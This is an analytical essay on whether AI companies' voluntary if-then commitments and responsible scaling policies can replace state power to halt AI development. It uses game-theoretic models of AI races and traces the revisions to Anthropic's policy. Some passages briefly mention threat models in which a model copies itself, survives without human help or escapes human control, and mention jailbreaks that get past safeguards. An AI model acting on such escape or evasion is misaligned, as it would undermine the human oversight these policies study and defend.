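# Can AI developers' if-then commitments replace state power to halt AI development?

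## What if-then commitments promise and what a credible stop requires

An if-then commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to have stated safeguards in place if one of its models reaches a stated level of a dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company also promises to delay training or release until it has those safeguards. About a dozen companies have published policies of this kind since 2023, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These four are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the most capable level in existence.

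AI companies write their own if-then commitments, decide what they mean and can amend them. People who study AI governance therefore disagree about how well these commitments would restrain development. Supporters point out that a company can adopt one in months, without waiting for a legislature or a treaty. Sceptics reply that a halt will not last if it depends on the goodwill of the company that stands to lose from it, and that only states can make it last.

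### How the promise works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, set it out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His formula is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay deployment, development or both, if needed, until the mitigations are ready. Capability X is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". The promise to delay is the pause commitment, and without it the formula would do little more than list the mitigations required for each capability.

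In an example Karnofsky works through in detail, the capability X is the ability to coach a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" mean more than 10 per cent. The safeguards Y must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. A developer that cannot ensure both should not deploy the model or even store it.

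In a hypothetical example, a company called Larkfield tests its new model each time the computing power spent on training has grown fourfold. It first runs a quick test, a set of biology questions, and the model outscores the company's own experts. That proves little about whether the model could help someone make a real weapon, so Larkfield runs a slower test. Forty volunteers with no biology training attempt a harmless laboratory task about as hard as making a pathogen, half with the model's help and half with only a search engine. Eleven of the 20 assisted volunteers succeed, compared with two of the other 20. Larkfield's policy sets the threshold at success by half of the assisted group, so the model has crossed it.

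The "then" part of the commitment now applies. The filters that block weapons questions are nearly ready, but security is poor because several hundred employees can reach the machines that hold the weights. Larkfield stops the training run, locks down the weights and spends five months building an isolated network. Hired attackers try to break in and fail, the board signs off, and training resumes. Larkfield releases the model to the public later, after a team of experts has tried and failed to get past its filters.

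The pause in this story has no fixed length, because it ends when the safeguard works. The process also depends on judgement at nearly every step. Anthropic (2023) set out a similar sequence in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), including the fourfold testing interval and a safety margin, so that a test would trigger a pause somewhat before the model became dangerous. But Anthropic's procedure also included an option that Larkfield did not use. After pausing, staff could conclude that the test had been too cautious, design a new one, update the policy and resume training. This option is sensible because early tests are crude, but it is also where a company under pressure would be most tempted to conclude that the danger was not real.

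### From one policy to a dozen

The idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the intellectual content. METR wanted such a policy to cover the limits beyond which scaling is unsafe, the protections that contain the risk, the evaluations that give early warning, the response if protections lag behind, and accountability to outsiders. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation. Anthropic thanked Christiano and ARC Evals in the policy, and committed to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures.

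OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks. Governments then took up the idea, and at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East had agreed to a common set of promises. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, committed each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

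On paper, this promise is stronger than many people remember because it covers development as well as release. But the text calls the commitments voluntary and allows each company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly. Companies set the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or divulge commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

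Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025. This is the general name for a document that sets out a company's thresholds, safeguards and decision rules. According to METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

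### Training, internal use and public release

A promise to "delay" a model can mean that the company will stop training it, keep its own staff from using it, or withhold it from the public.

The difference matters because, according to Anthropic's first policy, some risks arise from just possessing a powerful model, which a thief might copy or which might escape human control. Only halting training or very strong security deals with those risks. Other risks arise from use, which for Anthropic included use by its own employees as well as by customers. METR made a similar distinction. In its bioweapons example, a developer that cannot stop users from getting dangerous help must not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot protect the model's weights must secure them as best it can and build no more models of that kind until its security is good enough.

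Most public argument about pledges concerns release, the easiest of the three to see and the least demanding. A company that only withholds a model from customers can keep training it and use it to help build the next one. From outside, this may look like a pause even though capabilities keep rising. In December 2025, METR counted nine of the twelve policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Three companies (Naver, Amazon and xAI) had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development.

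### The power a state would need

The alternative to relying on promises is state-backed stopping power, meaning governments' legal, technical and institutional ability to detect and halt frontier AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a global halt, calls this an "off switch". In its April 2026 *Summary* of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI argues that governments could build the means to stop AI development, such as the ability to monitor advanced chips, without first agreeing that they should use them. It favours starting early because construction could take years. It also describes the present arrangement as close to "light-touch", with governments leaving the key decisions to companies. State-backed stopping power is therefore mostly a proposal, and a fair comparison is between existing promises and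 systems that governments have yet to build.

### Five tests of a credible stop

A stop is credible if others have good reason to expect it to start when it should and to rely on it once it has started. It has to pass five tests: the trigger fires, the company obeys, outsiders can tell whether the company has obeyed, the stop covers rivals, and the stop lasts. A halt run by governments would have to pass the same tests, but the company's obedience would depend on enforcement.

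Deciding whether an if-then commitment has been triggered is harder than the formula suggests. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that most tests of the time were much easier than the dangerous task itself, so a developer could be reassured when a model failed but learned little when it passed. He proposed adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, and argued that a developer should assume the danger is real once a model does well on them. Anthropic (2026) described running into the same problem in a review of its policy. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared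 by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It conceded that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

A developer's commitment to pause is tested only when pausing would mean losing revenue and ground to competitors. The managers who would face those losses are often the people who interpret the policy and propose changes to it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required board approval for amendments and allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. A developer that publicly retreats from its policy loses some reputation and staff trust, so even a policy it can change is some constraint. One critic argued otherwise in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's 2026 defence of Anthropic's decision to restructure its policy, claiming that a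 promise is no commitment at all if its maker can change it at any time. It remains unclear whether the loss of reputation and trust is enough to make a developer keep its commitment.

Rivals and governments can act on a company's halt only if they can tell that it has stopped. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would still score only 54 per cent, three times the median score.

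The designers of if-then commitments worried from the start about rivals who hadn't made them. METR warned in 2023 that if cautious developers slow down while incautious ones go as fast as they can, the world may end up less safe. It proposed an escape clause, which lets a company relax its own safeguards, usually because a competitor lacks comparable ones. Before using METR's clause, a company must have exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and it must tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe. Karnofsky's version for the Carnegie Endowment is looser, letting a company "cease adhering" if a developer outside the arrangement is close to building more capable models. Either clause makes the promise easier to sign, but also turns it into a competitor-contingent commitment, which stops binding the company when competition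 is fiercest.

How long a pause might last gets too little attention. Larkfield's lasted only five months because its engineers knew how to build what was missing. METR warned that some capabilities might require an indefinite pause, until basic science had advanced. In 2023 Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. But money may not be the main constraint. Anthropic's 2026 review cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged that securing model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. A company that paused because it lacked that security would probably have to wait for government help before it could resume.

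A single developer can do a good deal about triggers, obedience and visibility on its own, but it can't control its rivals. A pause becomes harder to sustain with each month that they keep advancing.

### Substitute or step

Those gaps matter most if a pledge is meant to replace state power. It then has to pass all five tests, because nothing else will make the developer stop. A pledge meant as a step towards state power can fail some of the five and still succeed if it makes good law more likely. It might do so by showing which model tests and safeguards are practical, or by getting companies used to the principle that some results require them to stop.

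Most early advocates claimed only that if-then commitments were a step toward regulation. Christiano wrote in 2023 that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because companies were unlikely to adopt them universally or submit to adequate oversight, and because the public should demand more safety than developers would choose for themselves. He thought good policies could reduce risk a great deal, perhaps tenfold, and would make effective regulation more likely. He would have had serious reservations if he had thought they made it less likely. METR took the same position, but it added the sentence saying the commitments were no substitute for regulation only in October 2023, a month after publication, when readers worried that it had implied otherwise.

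In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered to governments in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive called such policies "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, welcomed the Seoul promises but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

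Karnofsky was the most explicit about enforcement. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, he warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He added that dangerous capabilities will get cheaper to develop over time, putting them within reach of developers who have made no commitments. He sketched a timetable of one or two years of voluntary experiment, then formal standards and outside audits, then regulation once the practices had matured, perhaps as soon as about two years after he wrote. He thought the law should eventually restrict developers more than they would restrict themselves.

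Anthropic's published statements gave some people grounds to expect that it would stop on the strength of its pledge alone, whatever legislators did. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement supporting British policy on the subject, stressed that it was adopting its RSP "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the RSP's most notable aspect. In the 2026 discussion, Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, maintained that all his writing on if-then commitments had relied on policy action for its effect. A critic answered that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company in advance. This evidence is weaker because it rests on one person's recollections of private conversations, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics and could not recall hearing such claims himself.

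Governments have so far written only part of these policies into law. Anthropic says in its review that policies like its own helped inform rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks, but that federal action in the United States has been slow. One early advocate wrote in the 2026 discussion that the case for these policies had always depended on their becoming regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely. If that is right, the pledges have to substitute for regulation, which most of their designers never expected them to be able to do.

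## What the theory of commitment predicts when developers compete

For now, a developer's promise to pause has to hold mostly without enforcement. Economists have studied such promises for decades, usually through games, which are simplified situations where each party's result depends on what the others choose. A game can show what must be true for a company to keep a promise it could profit from breaking, though it can't forecast what a particular company will do.

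### Why a promise to stop is hard to keep

Suppose two developers have promised to stop at the same capability threshold. Both reach it, and each must decide whether to stop or continue without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below rate each outcome for the developer in the left-hand column, counting its profit, its position in the industry and the danger to itself.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
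|---|---|---|
| **Developer stops** | 3 | 1 |
| **Developer continues** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival stops, the developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If the rival continues, the developer gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Continuing is better either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing in the same form.

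Making a promise beforehand changes none of these numbers. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) illustrates the difficulty with a kidnapper who would like to release his captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive would promise silence, but both men know that once free he would have no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggests that the captive give the kidnapper a damaging secret, which the kidnapper could reveal if the captive talked. A promise becomes credible when the person making it gives up the freedom to break it, or arranges to suffer for doing so. A company that can amend its own frontier safety policy has kept most of that freedom.

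If a developer continues after promising to stop, and is caught with probability *p* and penalised *F*, its expected loss is *p* × *F*. Continuing is worth 1 more than stopping in either column of the table, so it will stop only if *p* × *F* is greater than 1. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 5, which is more than the best payoff in the game. Even a penalty of 4, which would take everything a cheat had won, would deter cheating only if the chance of detection were above 25 per cent.

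The promises companies have made so far carry little formal penalty if broken. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Li Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

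The calculation assumes that the developers choose once and at the same moment, have equal stakes, and care only about their average result. It also assumes that anyone caught continuing is penalized, whatever the rivals did, and that the gain from cheating stays fixed. That last assumption probably favors commitments too much, because the gain can grow during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that keep acquiring chips, so a country that secretly resumes can move faster the longer the pause has lasted. In its example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months once the pause had lasted two years. After about 19 months, voluntary cooperation is no longer worth the cost of the monitoring it requires. The figures are illustrative, but companies that kept buying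 chips during a pause would face the same problem.

### What could take the place of a fine

Rivals can punish cheating themselves if they face the same choice repeatedly. Each developer can threaten to continue development in every later round if the other cheats. A developer that cheats then gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round, because both get 2 instead of 3. The threat deters cheating if a developer values each round at least half as much as the one before, but it fails if the developer expects the current round to settle who wins.

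Advocates of pledges most often mention damage to reputation as the penalty for breaking them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's promise to pause had raised the stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. They also report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments when it dropped the promise in February 2026. The risk of losing that trust evidently wasn't enough to prevent the change. The penalty is also weaker for a developer that nobody regards as careful, because it has little reputation to lose.

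Experienced AI researchers are hard to replace, so they have leverage over their employers. But employees who worry about the pace of development may prefer a joint slowdown to one by their own employer. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. A threat to resign over a broken pledge would put more pressure on a single company than this statement does, but employees may be reluctant to make it if they think rivals will carry on regardless.

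Customers can punish a careless developer by leaving. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this in its model of a race, where teams that skip safety precautions move faster and win a larger share of the market, but earn nothing from that share if they are exposed. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a team's speed. Against a single careful rival, the team would take two thirds of the market instead of half, so the chance of exposure would have to exceed one quarter to make carelessness unprofitable. This calculation leaves out the large extra prize for finishing the race first, which would raise the required chance. Customers also see only what a company releases, so they are poorly placed to punish it for a training run that should have stopped.

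Liability, the duty to pay for harm, applies only after the harm happens. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that. Liability also depends on courts, so it is already partly a state power.

Developers will weigh all of these penalties against the money at stake. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years. Private penalties may well be enough to make a company delay a release for a few weeks while it finishes a filter, but they look too small to make it stop training for a year while it keeps paying for computing and its rivals advance.

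### When developers would rather stop together

A developer that takes the danger seriously may prefer that both stop, since a catastrophe would destroy its own business too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would prefer to continue alone. Suppose such a developer gets 4 if both stop and 3 if it continues alone, with the other payoffs unchanged at 2 if both continue and 1 if it stops alone. This is an assurance game, so called because each side will stop if it is sufficiently sure that the other will.

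A developer does better on average by stopping only when the probability *q* that its rival stops is above one half. Stopping is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, on average, while continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*.

Better-than-even odds that a single rival will stop seem achievable. With five rivals, the developer needs better-than-even odds that all of them will stop. If each is 90 per cent reliable and they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 59 per cent (0.9⁵), so stopping is still the better choice. If each is 85 per cent reliable, the chance is 44 per cent, and stopping is no longer the better choice. Each rival must therefore be at least about 87 per cent reliable. This means a halt can collapse even when every company wants it and each would very probably have honoured it.

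These figures also assume that a single defector spoils the halt completely, leaving those who stopped with 1, and that the rivals decide independently. A defector far behind the frontier might do less damage. And if all five rivals respond to the same event, such as an alarming test result or a law that binds them all, 85 per cent reliability for each could mean close to 85 per cent for the group. A law can thus help sustain a halt even among willing companies, by giving each a reason to expect the others to stop.

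Rivals may also respond to what a developer does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and there is some behavioural evidence for this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race based their choices partly on whether their opponent had just played safe. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Although the participants were not running AI companies, the results suggest that a developer that pauses alone may encourage rivals to show restraint, but will also fall behind and be more tempted to cut corners.

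Some private penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Customers and journalists might condemn a developer that carried on after everyone else had stopped, but not object if the whole industry carried on. If a developer that continues alone faces an expected penalty of more than 1, its payoff falls from 4 to below the 3 it would get if both stopped, so each developer will stop if it expects the other to. The penalty does nothing to end a race already under way, because it doesn't apply when both developers continue.

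### What the models of AI races add

A payoff table doesn't show where its numbers come from. Formal models of AI races are attempts to derive them from factors such as the number of competitors, the value of winning and the size of the danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential paper, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity, which is how bad it would find a rival's success, from 0 (no worse than its own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

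Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is at its maximum, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Two teams will each choose a safety level of one half, giving a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams will each choose one fifth, giving an 80 per cent chance. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and cuts it to 60 per cent with five. Competitors can therefore show restraint without an enforcer if there are few of them and they don't much mind losing to each other.

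Armstrong and colleagues also found that information usually increases the risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the two-team risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team with a narrow lead knows that being careful could lose it the race. This seems to count against the transparency that advocates of if-then commitments want, although teams in the model choose their safety levels only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a rival that cheats.

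In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

The outcome depends mainly on how large the risk is. If the risk is low, the firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so neither wants a bargain. At intermediate levels, both prefer pacing, but either racing or pacing can sustain itself, as in an assurance game. If the risk is high enough, pacing can still sustain itself but unconditional racing cannot, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This result doesn't require a government, but it does require firms to see the danger clearly and fear for their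 own profits.

Pacing also requires each firm to see the other's progress. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing holds only if that delay is short enough. If the delay is longer, both firms would prefer to pace but can't trust each other to do it, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's internal work, could shorten the delay.

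Gan uses an example with three equal developers to estimate how much faster they move when they compete than when they choose a pace together. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent when they race and 6 per cent under the rule. The 75 per cent is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate of the real risk.

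On Gan's scale of accumulated danger, 0.12 corresponds to an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. A racing developer will accept another month's delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of danger, while the three developers acting together would accept it if it removed at least 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and a smaller part from each developer counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. If all three slowed to a common pace, each would gain by speeding up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to that pace would not hold.

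### Whether a lone pause could make the world less safe

In his 2026 defence of Anthropic's new policy, Karnofsky argued that a lone pause could be counterproductive. Some companies close behind the leader, he argued, would treat its pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He therefore denied that the situation was a prisoner's dilemma. If some rivals prefer racing together to stopping together, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, an offer to stop if they do would not persuade them. Something else would have to change their minds or force them to stop.

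The wider argument is that AI risk is a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every developer does and no single developer can remove it. *Who Can Say No?* makes the same point and adds that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Williams and Freund also think the problem is real, but they add that its logic implies Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

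In Gan's figures, catastrophe becomes less likely even if only one of the three developers holds back. When one cuts its research to the cooperative level, the other two reduce the share of their computing power devoted to research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is only 27 per cent of the improvement a common rule would bring. But if winning were worth less compared with what each developer keeps anyway, rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up slightly.

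The developers in Gan's model are all equally careful, but Anthropic's argument depends on their being different. Anthropic argues that if it fell behind, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose three developers each contribute 10 units of danger. If one pauses, the total falls unless the other two become at least 50 per cent more dangerous as a result. If the pausing developer was careful and contributed only 4 units, a 20 per cent increase in the others' danger would cancel the benefit. The argument is therefore strongest for the most careful developer, whose pause removes the least danger, but any developer can believe that it is the most careful.

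One critic in the online discussion of Karnofsky's defence objected that a company has stopped being cautious, whatever its intentions, if it keeps up with a reckless rival by moving just as fast. This doesn't refute Karnofsky's argument, since a company might match a rival's speed and still take better precautions. But to justify continuing, the company needs to show what those precautions are, rather than make a general claim to be more responsible.

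Karnofsky argues convincingly against a company promising to pause automatically, regardless of what its rivals do. But his argument doesn't show that pausing alone would usually make things worse. That depends on how much rivals would speed up, how much riskier they are than the company that pauses, and whether that company could continue useful safety work. No one has measured any of these well.

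### The temptation not to declare a threshold

A company can break an if-then commitment without openly defying it, by deciding that its model has not reached the threshold. The more the company would lose by carrying out the "then" part, the more tempting this becomes.

Karnofsky described the problem from inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, because the necessary safeguards were out of reach. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he didn't think the company had actually made unreasonable judgements. His account is evidence of the temptation from someone well placed to observe it, though he was also arguing for the policy change that removed it.

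In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that declares a crossing and stops alone gets 1, while one that finds a reason not to declare it gets 2. The penalty needed to offset that difference is again 1 divided by the chance of detection, but detection is harder here. Outsiders might notice a large training run that should have stopped, but to expose a convenient judgement they would have to show that an ambiguous test result should have led the company to a different conclusion. If they had a 5 per cent chance of showing that, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

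Anthropic's remedy was to make it easier to be candid. Its periodic Risk Reports are meant to describe the danger as it is, and a finding of high risk does not automatically stop development. This probably does help, but it also makes such a finding less useful to anyone who was relying on it to trigger a halt. Williams and Freund note that keeping the old promise with its escape clause would have similarly tempted the company to argue that its model added little to the risk from its competitors.

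Another remedy is to keep the consequence severe but have someone who wouldn't bear it judge whether the threshold has been crossed. Governments would need an independent judge too, because a law that required a halt at a threshold but let each company interpret its own tests would create the same temptation, with a larger penalty.

### A pause as a signal

The main reply to Karnofsky is that a pause by one company could change what other people do. A company that gives up revenue to pause is hard to accuse of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the decision to release the model.

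Karnofsky doubted that the signal would work in the political conditions of early 2026. He expected ambiguity like that in Anthropic's biology tests to last a long time, leaving companies unable to persuade others of the danger. He thought a company that paused during that period would look deluded, and that people might take its next warning less seriously. He added that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, but a company that stops may soon lose the lead.

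He identifies a real limit. A costly pause shows that a company believes its warning, but not that the warning is correct. The pause's effect therefore depends on what evidence the company can share and whether anyone in government is ready to act.

Still, a firm that pauses may be able to resume if its rival does not follow. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead slows to the speed of safety progress until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the firm resumes too and earns 0.3396 on their scale, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing throughout. If the rival slows down too, the same formulas give about 0.370. By these numbers, slowing down is worth trying if the rival has a better than 17 per cent chance of following. The example leaves out the lost investors and recruits that worried Karnofsky, and real losses could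 be far larger. But a leader that can change course needs a much lower chance of success than one that must stop for good.

The remaining objection is that if a developer announces in advance that it won't stop alone, its rivals have less reason to expect it to stop at all. In the game with five rivals, continuing becomes the better choice if each rival's reliability falls from 90 to 85 per cent. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, particularly on pausing.

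Karnofsky replied that no frontier company was going to pause for long on its own, so admitting this did little harm. Williams and Freund had also thought a pause by Anthropic unlikely. If rivals shared that view, the announcement can't have changed their expectations much. But if some had believed the pledge, the announcement removed one of their reasons to keep their own pledges.

A developer could soften the effect by promising to stop if its main rivals do, which is a sensible strategy in an assurance game. But if every developer waits for the others, the promise gives none of them a reason to stop first. Karnofsky was also wary of tying firm commitments to competitors' behaviour, because a company has great difficulty finding out what safeguards its rivals use or how capable their unreleased models are.

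## What the written policies oblige companies to do

A company makes the promises in its frontier safety policy to nobody in particular and can withdraw them, so the policy is not a contract. But it helps to read it as a lawyer would read a contract, asking what event requires a delay, who decides that the event has happened, what exceptions apply and who can change the wording. Anthropic's answers have changed a great deal. The company published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

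### The 2023 promise

Anthropic organised its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It classed its models of the time as ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks chosen to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

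If Anthropic paused and confirmed that a model was close to the next level, it could resume training only after defining that level and putting the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, staff had to lock down its weights immediately, and executives had to consider deleting them.

Under a narrow exception for emergencies, Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it. The company would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as it could. Carelessness by an ordinary competitor did not qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models as part of the background risk when assessing the risk from its own. If those models pose a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that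 "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

Anthropic left ASL-4, the level for more powerful models, undefined, but promised to define the tests for it before training any model that needed ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Instead, it would review its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

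### The wider exception of 2024

From 15 October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

But crossing a threshold had become less likely to lead to a pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. For example, Anthropic might block certain answers or move the model's weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, though it expected this to be rare. Anthropic also had to pause training of any equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security was in place, but it could continue training without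 the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic added an escape clause in a footnote to the rule on amendments. The clause applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

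This exception was much broader than the one for emergencies. It covered any developer, not just an obviously malicious one, and Anthropic no longer had to wait for an imminent catastrophe or consult a government first. It also let Anthropic treat other companies' models as a reason to relax its own requirements, which it had ruled out in 2023. The change log listed eleven notable changes but not this one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still contained the clause word for word.

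When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also disclosed some lapses under the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the required safety margin, a sixfold gap in effective computing power between the model and the danger level. It judged that neither lapse had created much risk. The new policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic argued that rushing makes tests worse and that nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. Those reasons are plausible and the lapses were small, but a company that can restore compliance by changing the rule could do the same after a serious lapse.

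A more important revision came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, than from theft by a few employees. This may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first applied it to a model.

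### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic previously promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, which implied that it would stop alone if necessary. It dropped that implied promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 as version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most capable states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is only to do work that might achieve this level of safety: completing ambitious research projects on security, keeping records of all critical development work, using AI to search those records for problems,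 and publishing the results.

Anthropic attributed the change to ambiguous test results, slow federal action, safeguards it might be unable to build alone, and doubts about the value of pausing on its own. It considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic made the change before its old promise required it to stop. In the new policy, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

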